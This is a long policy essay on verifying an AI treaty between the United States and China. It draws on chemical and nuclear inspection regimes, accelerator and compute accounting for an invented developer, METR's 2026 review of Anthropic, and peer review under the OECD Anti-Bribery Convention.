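Such discrepancies are normal. According to the OPCW (2024), states declared 835 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold for 2022, and the exporting and importing states' figures disagreed for 592 of them (71%). These mismatches involved 94 states, about half of the OPCW's members. The share was the same three years earlier, at 581 of 817 transfers, and the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* describes the rates before that as consistent.

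Most of the causes are probably innocent. A cargo that leaves Rotterdam in December and reaches Mumbai in January counts as an export in one year and an import in the next. One customs office may record the country that made a chemical, while another records the country that shipped it. A small importer may not know that it has to report at all. National laws also cause mismatches. The American exemption for diluted Schedule 3 chemicals, for example, can leave an import without a matching export. The World Trade Organization notes that the parties have adopted common reporting rules to reduce the discrepancies. However, the share has hardly moved.

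A check that raises an alarm seven times in ten is not much use. If one mismatch in a hundred concealed a diversion, the 592 mismatches would include about six real cases, and investigators would have to resolve nearly 600 clerical problems to find them all. A government that wanted to divert 35 tonnes could reasonably hope that nobody would investigate the resulting mismatch.

Matching works far better for Schedule 1 chemicals. States declared ten transfers for 2022, and the sending and receiving governments had both reported nine of them. Transfers are few, and both governments must notify the OPCW of each one in advance. Accelerators resemble Schedule 1 chemicals in some ways, because each one is expensive and has a serial number. An AI treaty could therefore require the seller's and the buyer's governments to report each large shipment before it leaves, instead of relying on a comparison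 of annual totals afterwards.

### How the IAEA evaluates a whole state

The IAEA checks whether everything it knows about a country is consistent. Its analysts work out how the country could obtain material for a bomb, for example by enriching uranium or by separating plutonium from spent fuel, and what equipment, buildings and skills each route would need. They then look for signs of these in the country's declarations, inspectors' findings, trade data, scientific papers, satellite images and information from other governments. If a country declares no enrichment work but one of its firms imports the special steel and electrical equipment that centrifuges need, the analysts have found an inconsistency, and the IAEA can use complementary access to visit the firm.

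Inspectors send environmental samples to a laboratory, which can tell from the particles in them how far the uranium was enriched. Removing every such particle from a building is very difficult.

In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, and chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount present in a sample shows when the separation took place. The IAEA's samples pointed to several separations over about three years. American satellite images also showed two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste, which North Korea had not declared as such. The IAEA asked to inspect them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The evidence showed that the declaration was false, but not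 whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to a few grams or enough for a bomb.

Using other governments' intelligence is controversial. Russia has argued that evaluating whole states gives the IAEA too much discretion and lets countries feed it material about their rivals. This objection would be stronger under an AI treaty between the United States and China, since most of the intelligence about each would come from the other. A treaty body could address it by using intelligence only to decide where to look and basing its findings on what its own inspectors measured there. In North Korea, for example, samples taken by the IAEA itself contradicted the country's declaration.

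### Why a missing site is harder to find than a false figure

Suppose a state declares 40 data centres, and the figures for four of them are false. If inspectors visit ten at random and always recognise a false figure, they have a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four. With 20 visits, the chance is about 95%. But if the state also has a 41st data centre that it never declared, inspectors have no chance of visiting it, however many declared sites they select.

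OPCW inspectors find many errors at declared sites. In 2023, they recommended adding information to the declaration after 116 of 196 industrial inspections. Two of the plants they visited turned out not to be subject to inspection because their declarations contained mistakes. Inspectors took samples during only one of the 196 inspections, although sampling might reveal an undeclared chemical.

Inspectors sometimes find evidence of undeclared work at declared sites. In Syria, they found a chemical warfare agent in large storage containers at a production facility that the government said had never made that agent. The Syrian authorities could not explain the finding, and in April 2021 the OPCW added it to its list of open issues. Syria then refused a visa to the OPCW team's lead technical expert, and the full team did not hold another round of consultations until October 2023.

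A verifier can estimate how many sites are missing from a state's declaration only if it has a total from another source. For AI, the most promising total is the number of accelerators.

### What a large developer can't easily hide

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking accelerators from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced accelerators, while a developer could spread a training run over many ordinary-looking buildings.

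Sales records are the natural starting point. Suppose a chip maker's books show that Larkmoor, the invented developer, bought 130,000 accelerators, but Larkmoor declared only 100,000. The other 30,000 may be in a warehouse, on a ship or with another company that bought them second-hand. They could also perform a training run of about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, nearly as large as the one Larkmoor declared. As with chemicals, the verifier can ask about the mismatch, though here serial numbers make the answer easier to check.

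A government can't easily falsify a record that another country holds. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced accelerators that American companies design, so records of them also exist outside the United States. Bringing Taiwan into a treaty that China has joined would be awkward, however. China increasingly makes its own accelerators, and the seller's and the buyer's records of those are both in China. Other countries would have to estimate production from indirect evidence, such as China's imports of chip-making machines.

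Electricity use at this scale is hard to conceal, and outsiders have already used evidence of it to test a claim about an AI company. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, applied for a permit for 15 gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, and the city's mayor said that only 15 of the 35 on the site were running. Aerial thermal images commissioned by the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, showed 33 turbines giving off heat. Utilities' records would not have shown how many turbines were running, because the turbines were on the company's own site.

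Satellite images show where a large data centre is, how fast it is growing and how much cooling equipment it has. The research group Epoch AI combines these images with permits and company statements to estimate the power of the largest sites. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, since the images do not show what the accelerators inside are computing.

Cloud providers know from their invoices how many accelerators each customer rented and for how long. If Larkmoor declared 20,000 rented accelerators and its provider reported 25,000, a treaty body could find the discrepancy by comparing the two figures, as the OPCW compares exports with imports. But no treaty body has a right to see these invoices, and the British bill's register of computing customers is still a proposal.

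| Evidence | What it can show | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' sales records | How many accelerators a company bought | The records exist, but no treaty body can demand them |
| Electricity records | Whether a site's consumption fits its declared accelerators | Utilities have them; power generated on site may be missing |
| Satellite and thermal images | Where a site is, its size and its cooling | In use |
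| Cloud providers' bills | Who rented how many accelerators, and when | The bills exist; handing them to a treaty body is a proposal |
| Inspectors who count accelerators | Whether the declared number is right | Possible as soon as a state grants access |
| Location checks built into accelerators | Roughly where an accelerator is | Early software exists; versions that resist tampering are proposals |
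| Sensors and network taps | Whether declared work accounts for the computing | Proposals |
| Re-running part of a training run | Whether the declared data and code produced the model | A proposal at this scale |

The location check measures how long an accelerator takes to exchange signals with servers in known places. Because signals can't travel faster than light, a short delay proves that the accelerator is near a particular server. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software of this kind. To cheat, an owner could try to extract the secret key that identifies an accelerator and use it to have a different machine near the server respond instead. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem.

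### Testing Larkmoor's declaration

Larkmoor declared 100,000 accelerators and one training run of 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days. Suppose inspectors count the accelerators and find that the number is right. Each one can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a well-run training run might achieve 40% of that. Ninety days are 7.776 million seconds, so the site could have performed:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

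This is three times the declared run, which would have needed about 32,000 of the accelerators. The other 68,000 may have served users, run experiments, or trained a second model with twice the computing of the declared one. Over the whole year, the site could have performed about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 13 times the declared run.

The estimate depends heavily on the 40%, which outsiders can't observe. If Larkmoor claimed to have achieved only 13%, the declared run would have taken all 100,000 accelerators, leaving no unexplained capacity. An engineer would find 13% suspiciously low for a company that spends billions of dollars on hardware. A claim of 25% would be harder to dispute and would reduce the unexplained capacity from 2.1 × 10²⁶ to about 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

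The site draws about 140 megawatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator including cooling, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. Larkmoor could hardly hide such a site, and it could not claim that two thirds of its accelerators had stood idle if the power company had supplied the full 140 megawatts throughout. But serving users also takes electricity, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a verifier would struggle to tell from power readings alone what kind of work the accelerators were doing, particularly if the developer was trying to mislead it. They think the readings would be more useful if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because inspectors could then record the power use of known work and compare other readings with it.

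Larkmoor's bills to its customers might explain the remaining capacity. Producing one token takes roughly two operations for each of a model's parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token. The unexplained 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough for 105 trillion tokens. If the bills cover only 30 trillion, Larkmoor still has to explain the rest. It may be able to, since accelerators usually work less efficiently when they serve users, and experiments produce no bills. But the verifier is then relying on the company's own records, because the outside evidence cannot show anything more about how Larkmoor used its accelerators.

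A treaty could avoid some of this investigation by limiting what the other 68,000 accelerators can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing accelerators into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A user's question and the model's answer contain little data and would pass easily. Training a large model across many groups would be impractical because the accelerators have to exchange enormous amounts of data. Larkmoor could no longer freely switch accelerators between serving and training, and better methods of distributed training could weaken the limit. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, also poses a problem because much of the computing goes into producing those attempts. The restricted groups could do that part and send the results to the accelerators that do the training.

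Other proposals would monitor the AI chips directly. Baker and colleagues describe on-chip features that would log traces of the chips' work, devices that would copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that would check whether the declared work accounts for the power used. These methods would cover declared data centres, but detecting a hidden one would require other evidence, such as reports from staff or intelligence services. Baker and colleagues conclude that owners could probably get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation.

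A hidden run could also be less conspicuous than Larkmoor's main site. A second run as large as the declared one would need about 32,000 accelerators, drawing 45 megawatts, for 90 days. If the state spread them over seven buildings with fewer than 5,000 accelerators each, each building would draw less than seven megawatts, which a factory might also use. Training across several sites is slower and harder, but Scher and Thiergart warn that a state that had agreed not to train large models would probably cheat this way, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. The verifier could not easily identify such buildings from electricity records or satellite images, so it would depend on knowing how many accelerators the state had in total.

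### Training data leaves almost no trace

A dataset of 50 trillion tokens takes up about 200 terabytes, which fits on ten large hard disks. One person could carry the disks out of a building in a suitcase. The dataset draws hardly any power and needs no special factory. Website operators may notice a program downloading their pages, but search engines constantly download pages too. If a developer has an existing model write the data, there may be no download or purchase for anyone to notice.

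Someone who can use the finished model can sometimes show that it was trained on a particular text, by getting it to recite long passages. But models can't recite most of what they saw in training, so a model that fails to recite a text may still have been trained on it.

The fingerprints in Larkmoor's declaration prove that it has not altered its archive since it filed them. To connect the archive to the model, a verifier would need something like "proof of training data", a method that Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed in 2023. Before training starts, Larkmoor commits to a random number that fixes the order of the training data, so it can't later choose an order to fit a false account. The verifier then re-runs the training between some of the daily copies of the model that Larkmoor saved. It can also test whether a copy does unusually well on the data that the records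 say was used just before the copy was saved. Models temporarily fit recent data more closely, so a copy that shows no such effect was probably trained on something else. In the researchers' own tests, on much smaller models than Larkmoor's, these methods caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat.

Re-running everything would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier has to take samples. If it re-runs ten of the 90 days and Larkmoor used undeclared data on only one day, the chance of picking that day is 11%. If Larkmoor did so on 20 days, the chance of picking at least one is about 93%. The method is therefore much better at exposing a largely false account than one that omits a small amount of data, and even a small amount can matter, for example if it teaches a model how to make a weapon. A developer might also design code or data to pass the re-run while concealing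 their effects. Baker and colleagues list tests for such tricks among the research still to be done.

Even a perfect proof would establish only that the declared data produced the declared model. Larkmoor could secretly train a larger model, have it write a trillion tokens of text, and train the declared model on that text. All the fingerprints would match and the re-runs would succeed. The verifier would see unusually good synthetic text and would have to ask which model wrote it.

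### What METR saw at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic voluntarily let outsiders examine the kind of internal evidence that a treaty inspector would want. From 12 August to 29 October, METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models. According to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing used for different kinds of training, and the company's forecasts for a future model.

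METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version expressed more doubt. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public statement may well have been correct, but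 it left out the company's doubts about whether the speedup was below a factor of two.

Internal data also changed the estimate. As Mowshowitz points out, someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace of progress had barely changed apart from one jump. The unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised it. METR could also rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause, which would have been very difficult for outsiders. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with too few responses. A careful reader can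 find a weak argument like this in the report, but needs the underlying data to work out a better figure.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Readers can't see the estimates of algorithmic progress, several key intermediate measures, or the details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. But METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. A treaty should copy this arrangement, because it lets a company protect secrets while readers still learn that evidence was withheld.

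Anthropic also dropped a planned check halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check concerned how the company divides its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. Outside evidence couldn't answer the corresponding question about Larkmoor, which is what the other 68,000 accelerators were doing. Under a voluntary arrangement, a company can withdraw the records that matter most, so an implementing law would have to remove that option.

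METR disclosed pressures on its independence. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. International inspectors depend less on a company's goodwill because they enter under a treaty, but some may also hope to work for a developer one day.

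In November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that reasons for not publishing the evidence did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

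Byrne's distinction is the right one for a treaty. The IAEA doesn't publish the fuel plant's accounts either, but its inspectors come from many countries and report to an organisation that answers to governments, including rivals of the plant's host country. METR is an American group that Anthropic invited in. Even if METR's estimate is right, the Chinese government would want inspectors it had helped choose to read the redacted evidence before it relied on the result.

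## Judging whether another state enforces its own law

An inspector who finds a false figure in the declaration of Larkmoor, the invented developer, doesn't yet know whether the national authority missed it, saw it and did nothing, or wrote it. The other parties need to know which, so they can judge how far to trust the declarations that nobody inspected.

### What outsiders can observe

Foreign governments can't watch another country's officials at work, but they can see some of the results, nearly all of which a determined government can fake.

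| What outsiders can look at | How a government could fake it | What makes faking harder |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the law | Pass a strict law and never apply it | Court rulings that apply it |
| The authority's budget and independence | Count staff who do other work; let a minister dismiss the director at will | Published accounts; a fixed term for the director |
| Audits made | Audit many small firms and skip the largest developer | A dated list of the companies audited |
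| Declarations corrected | Arrange for a friendly company to make a trivial mistake and correct it | The figures before and after, sent to the treaty body |
| Penalties imposed | Fine a small company, or fine a large one and repay it through a contract | Court records and company accounts |
| Treatment of employees who report violations | Publicise one reward and quietly dismiss everyone else | Private interviews with former employees |

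An authority's budget is more useful for showing that a state isn't enforcing its law than for showing that it is. The IAEA (2021), in its guidelines for reviewing national nuclear authorities, suggests asking whether an authority's budget has kept pace with inflation and the growth of its industry. For AI, an outsider could also work out the minimum staff needed. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for about 11 weeks to study one question at Anthropic. Doing the same once a year at 15 developers would take some 410 weeks of work, or about nine full-time specialists. An authority with three specialists can't be doing this, even if it reports that it is, but employing 30 doesn't prove that an authority is doing it, since they may be assigned to other work.

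Official ratings also need careful interpretation. In the early years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors graded each host government's cooperation as "good", "very good" or "excellent". Smithson reports that the United States consistently received "good", the lowest grade.

Testing an authority can reveal more than reading its statistics. In 2007 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, set up a sham company and applied to the nuclear regulator for a licence to hold radioactive material. The regulator issued one within 28 days without visiting the company. An AI treaty could allow a similar test, in which a developer agrees with the treaty body to leave 500 accelerators out of its declaration and the treaty body waits to see whether the national authority notices. The law would have to protect the developer from prosecution,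 and the test would fail if officials learned of it in advance.

### What a clean record means

If a national authority audits 50 firms in a year and publishes no corrections, the firms may all have filed accurate declarations, or the auditors may not have checked them very carefully.

Some made-up numbers show how to weigh the two explanations. Say that an honest authority would issue at least one correction in a year with probability 0.95, and a lax one with probability 0.2. An outsider who initially thought each equally likely would conclude, after a year without any corrections:

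P(honest) = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.80) ≈ 0.06

The chance that the authority is honest has fallen from 50% to about 6%. This result assumes that even honest companies make mistakes. Experience with chemical inspections supports that assumption, since OPCW inspectors recommended additions to the declaration after more than half of their industrial inspections in 2023.

A year without penalties is much weaker evidence of lax enforcement than a year without corrections, because deliberate violations are rarer than mistakes. If an honest authority had a 30% chance of finding something to punish in a year, and a lax one had a 2% chance, a year without penalties would lower the probability that the authority is honest only from 50% to 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.98), or about 42%. Outsiders should therefore ask for figures on corrections before they ask about fines.

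The judgment is also harder because there are few large AI developers, no more than about 15 under the abandoned American reporting rule. If each audit is as likely to produce a correction as in the example with 50 firms, a year without corrections at 15 firms still leaves about a 30% chance that the state is honest. After three such years, the chance would fall to 8%.

The calculation also assumes that governments do not act to influence its result. A deceitful government that knew outsiders were counting corrections would publish one every year. Outsiders could not then distinguish it from an honest one, and the count would tell them almost nothing. They need to know which companies the authority corrected, and by how much.

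### Questionnaires, advisory visits and peer review

The OPCW relies on questionnaires, and it counts 166 parties as having an implementing law based only on the provisions that governments say they have put in a statute, such as a clause on penalties. A country can have all of these provisions without ever having audited a company.

The IAEA goes further and sends reviewers. Since 2004 it has offered governments an advisory review of their national nuclear authority, which they must request, preferably a year ahead. The government agrees the scope with the IAEA, then assesses itself and submits the results at least two months before the visit. It must also agree to the choice of reviewers. Typically, four to seven reviewers spend three to seven working days reading laws, interviewing officials and visiting plants. The IAEA states that the mission is not an inspection, and the inspector on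 the team normally comes from a section that does not cover the host country. The government may correct factual errors in the draft report but cannot change the recommendations, and it decides whether anyone not directly involved may read them.

IAEA reviewers ask good questions about whether the national authority can enter a site at any time, whether it can punish a company, and whether it is separate from the bodies that promote nuclear energy. But the review suits an honest government that wants help, because a government with something to hide doesn't ask for one. By October 2021 the IAEA had carried out 24 missions in 23 countries, fewer than three every two years.

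The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, in force since 1999, requires parties to punish their own companies for bribing foreign officials and to undergo reviews of whether they do so. Enforcement may mean prosecuting an important employer for a bribe that won a contract abroad, which gives a government a reason not to enforce the law. A government asked to suspend its leading AI developer would face much the same temptation.

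The parties therefore examine one another. According to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*, reviewers visit the country, hear from officials, companies, academics and campaign groups, and write a public report with recommendations. All the parties sit in the Working Group, which adopts these reports by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot veto its own report. If a country still fails to act, the group can issue a press release or send a high-level mission, but it cannot impose a fine.

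### The BAE case

In 2004 Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO) began investigating whether the arms maker BAE Systems had paid bribes in connection with Al Yamamah, a series of arms sales to Saudi Arabia dating from the 1980s. BAE denied wrongdoing. In December 2006 the SFO dropped the inquiry.

The government's reason was national and international security. Saudi officials had allegedly threatened consequences if the investigation continued, and the British courts later proceeded on the basis that they had. The Independent reported that Prime Minister Tony Blair took full responsibility for the decision. It also reported claims that the inquiry was harming BAE's chances of another Saudi contract. In September 2007 Saudi Arabia agreed to buy 72 Typhoon fighters, which BAE helps to build.

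Article 5 of the Convention bars governments from letting the national economic interest, relations with another state or the identity of the company influence such a case. The other parties responded within weeks. In January 2007 the Working Group publicly expressed serious concerns, and in March it repeated them and ordered an extra review of Britain (OECD, 2007). Transparency International's *OECD report deplores UK anti-bribery record* (2008) described the partner states as "particularly incensed".

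Canada and France supplied the lead examiners, who sent Britain 125 questions. According to the OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008), the British reply left many of them unanswered, including some about Al Yamamah, and did not refer to the questions, so the examiners struggled to work out what was missing. They learned a good deal from internal documents and witness statements that the government released because two campaign groups had taken the SFO to court. The High Court ruled in April 2008 that dropping the inquiry had been unlawful, but the House of Lords reversed that ruling in July. Examiners would have had much less evidence in a country where nobody can sue the government.

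In October 2008 the Working Group said it was "disappointed and seriously concerned". It wanted a modern bribery law, and it wanted the attorney general, a member of the government, to lose the power to instruct the SFO on individual bribery cases. It also required quarterly written progress reports. The OECD (2008) warned that foreign business partners and development banks might need to check British companies more carefully, which gave exporters a commercial reason to want a new law.

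Parliament passed the Bribery Act in 2010. It created a specific offence of bribing foreign officials, made companies liable for failing to prevent bribery, and ended the need for the attorney general's consent to prosecute.

The review deserves some of the credit, though it is hard to say how much. The Working Group had been urging Britain to change its law since December 1999, and according to Transparency International, the government had promised to do so in June 2000. Public criticism alone had produced only a partial amendment. Further reform probably required the scandal as well, and the whole process took more than ten years. The SFO never reopened the Saudi inquiry, the case that had provoked the review.

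American prosecutors got further with BAE, which pleaded guilty in 2010 to charges that included making false statements about its anti-bribery programme, and paid $400 million. In Britain it agreed to pay £30 million over its accounting records in Tanzania. A country can thus punish a foreign company that does business there, even if the company's own government won't. The European Commission could do the same to an American AI developer that sells in Europe, but not to one that doesn't release its models outside the United States.

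Britain also got its first conviction for foreign bribery in 2008, during the review. The managing director of a small security company received a suspended sentence for paying £83,000 to two Ugandan officials. Nothing suggests that the police chose the case for show, but an outsider who only counted convictions would have seen British enforcement improve and missed the BAE case.

### How many parties enforce

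By the end of 2024, the parties had imposed criminal sanctions for foreign bribery on at least 752 individuals and 315 companies, along with 201 administrative and civil sanctions, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026). Yet 16 of the 46 parties had not reported any sanctions in a quarter of a century. Some of the 16 may have few companies that bid for contracts abroad, so, as with the authority that had issued no penalties, the lack of sanctions may reflect few violations rather than weak enforcement. New criminal sanctions on individuals have also fallen, from roughly 30 a year before 2022 to about 22 a year since.

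Countries also fail to carry out many of the OECD's recommendations. By its two-year follow-up, Italy had fully carried out 18, partly carried out seven, and not acted on 23 (National Law Review, *Italy’s Failure to Uphold Anti-Bribery Convention Exposed by OECD Report*, 2025). Spain had fully carried out 15 of 70 (National Law Review, *Spain’s Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, 2025). Governments still want to join the Anti-Bribery Convention, and Ukraine completed its accession procedure in December 2026 (Mukhina, *Ukraine joins OECD anti-bribery pact*, 2026).

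Peer review faces its hardest test when a powerful party changes its mind about enforcement. On 10 February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a pause in enforcing the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against foreign bribery, citing economic and national security. The statute did not change, so a reviewer who read only the law would have missed the pause. Other parties expressed concerns at the Working Group's meeting in March, according to the OECD (2025). The Justice Department resumed enforcement in June under narrower guidelines, but nothing suggests that the Working Group caused this.

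For an AI treaty, compulsory review is still the best of the three methods, because it examines what officials do and makes the result public. A treaty body would have to run it every year, since a cycle as long as Britain's would span several generations of models.

### Employees who go straight to the treaty body

Reviewers see only what a government shows them. The company's staff and the authority's own officials are the ones who know what happened to a file.

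Suppose an engineer at Larkmoor tells the national authority that the company has failed to report a training run. If the authority does nothing for 60 days, the law could allow her to take the same report to the treaty body, which would then learn about both the run and the authority's failure to act. Officials of the authority should have the same right, because they would know if a minister had told them to stop an audit.

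The main objection is that a rival's intelligence service could send in false reports, or recruit an engineer under cover of the treaty. The treaty body can limit the harm by treating a report only as a reason to look. It has no comparable remedy for retaliation. In 1986 the technician Mordechai Vanunu told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so no treaty covered what he revealed, but a legal right to report would offer little protection if a country's security service chose to ignore it. A lack of reports is ambiguous here too, since there may be nothing to report or everyone may be afraid.

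### Inspectors from the rival state

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil each had uranium-enrichment plants that the IAEA did not inspect, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. In 1991, after their presidents had visited each other's plants, the two countries founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Inspectors from each country check the other's plants, and many of them work for their own country's nuclear institutions the rest of the time.

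Besides checking plutonium and uranium, such an inspector deals with the other country's officials and reads the records they have approved, so she soon notices if nobody has checked them. She also has no reason to be lenient. The two governments might still agree to be lenient with each other, which is one reason the IAEA inspects the same plants and draws its own conclusions.

Secrecy caused disputes even under ABACC, the nuclear inspection agency shared by Argentina and Brazil. Brazil hid parts of its centrifuges behind panels, and in 2004 it argued with the IAEA over how much inspectors could see before the two settled on limited viewing. A bigger reason to doubt that ABACC can be copied for AI is that Argentina and Brazil had both returned to civilian rule and were losing interest in a bomb when they created it, while the United States and China are not losing interest in AI.

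### Why nobody requests a challenge inspection

In 1984, Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft of the chemical treaty and proposed inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal. Smithson called the idea revolutionary. The Convention contains a weaker version, which she described in 1999 as untested. No party appears to have requested such an inspection since.

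Governments also have practical reasons not to request an inspection, besides the fears of retaliation and of exposing intelligence sources that Tucker suggested had held back the United States over Iran. Inspectors need give only 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country, but the accused government may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. That gives it up to five days to clean up, and if the inspectors find nothing, it can claim that they have cleared it. Parties can also send formal questions, which are less confrontational than an inspection. In October 2021, 45 of them did so to Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok nerve agent. Russia replied with questions of its own, and none of the 45 asked for an inspection.

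The IAEA's nearest equivalent, the special inspection, has fared little better. North Korea refused one in 1993. *IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues, 2019) lists special inspections among the powers that states have again begun to contest, and urges IAEA staff and member states to rebut baseless objections.

A quota of inspections would probably work better. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at declared bases without having to accuse the other of anything. The two countries carried out more than 300 before the pandemic halted inspections in 2020. An AI treaty could, for example, allow each party to inspect any six data centres a year without giving a reason. A request would then reveal little about the requesting government's sources and would not start a diplomatic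 crisis.

### What Washington and Beijing might accept

Neither government has publicly committed to any of these methods for AI, and outside experts cannot commit on their behalf. What the two governments would accept can only be inferred from what they have accepted in other fields, where the stakes were usually lower.

The United States and China would both accept questionnaires and voluntary advisory visits, which require almost nothing of them. Compulsory peer review is plausible too. China has not joined the Anti-Bribery Convention, but both countries belong to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. Examiners from other governments and international bodies visit each member and judge how well its authorities enforce the rules. The task force published critical reports on the United States in 2016 and on China in 2019.

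Inspectors from the rival state are a harder case, though there are precedents. From 1988 the Soviet Union stationed inspectors outside a rocket-motor plant in Utah owned by a private company, Hercules, and American inspectors did the same at a Soviet missile factory. China has never accepted such inspections for its weapons. In 2022, however, after Congress had threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges, China let American regulators inspect the work of those companies' auditors in Hong Kong. Beijing might therefore let foreigners read a limited set of AI records in an agreed place if refusing meant losing something, such as access to chips. Accepting a quota of visits to data centres on the mainland would be a much larger step.

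China and the United States seem least likely to agree to direct reporting by employees. Chinese law already restricts what companies may give foreign authorities, and American officials would probably treat an engineer who described a military training run to an international body as a leaker. The two states might agree to a channel only for reporting undeclared accelerators. They would find it much easier to sign a clause on challenge inspections, since both have been bound by the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997 and neither has ever had to admit an inspector under that clause.
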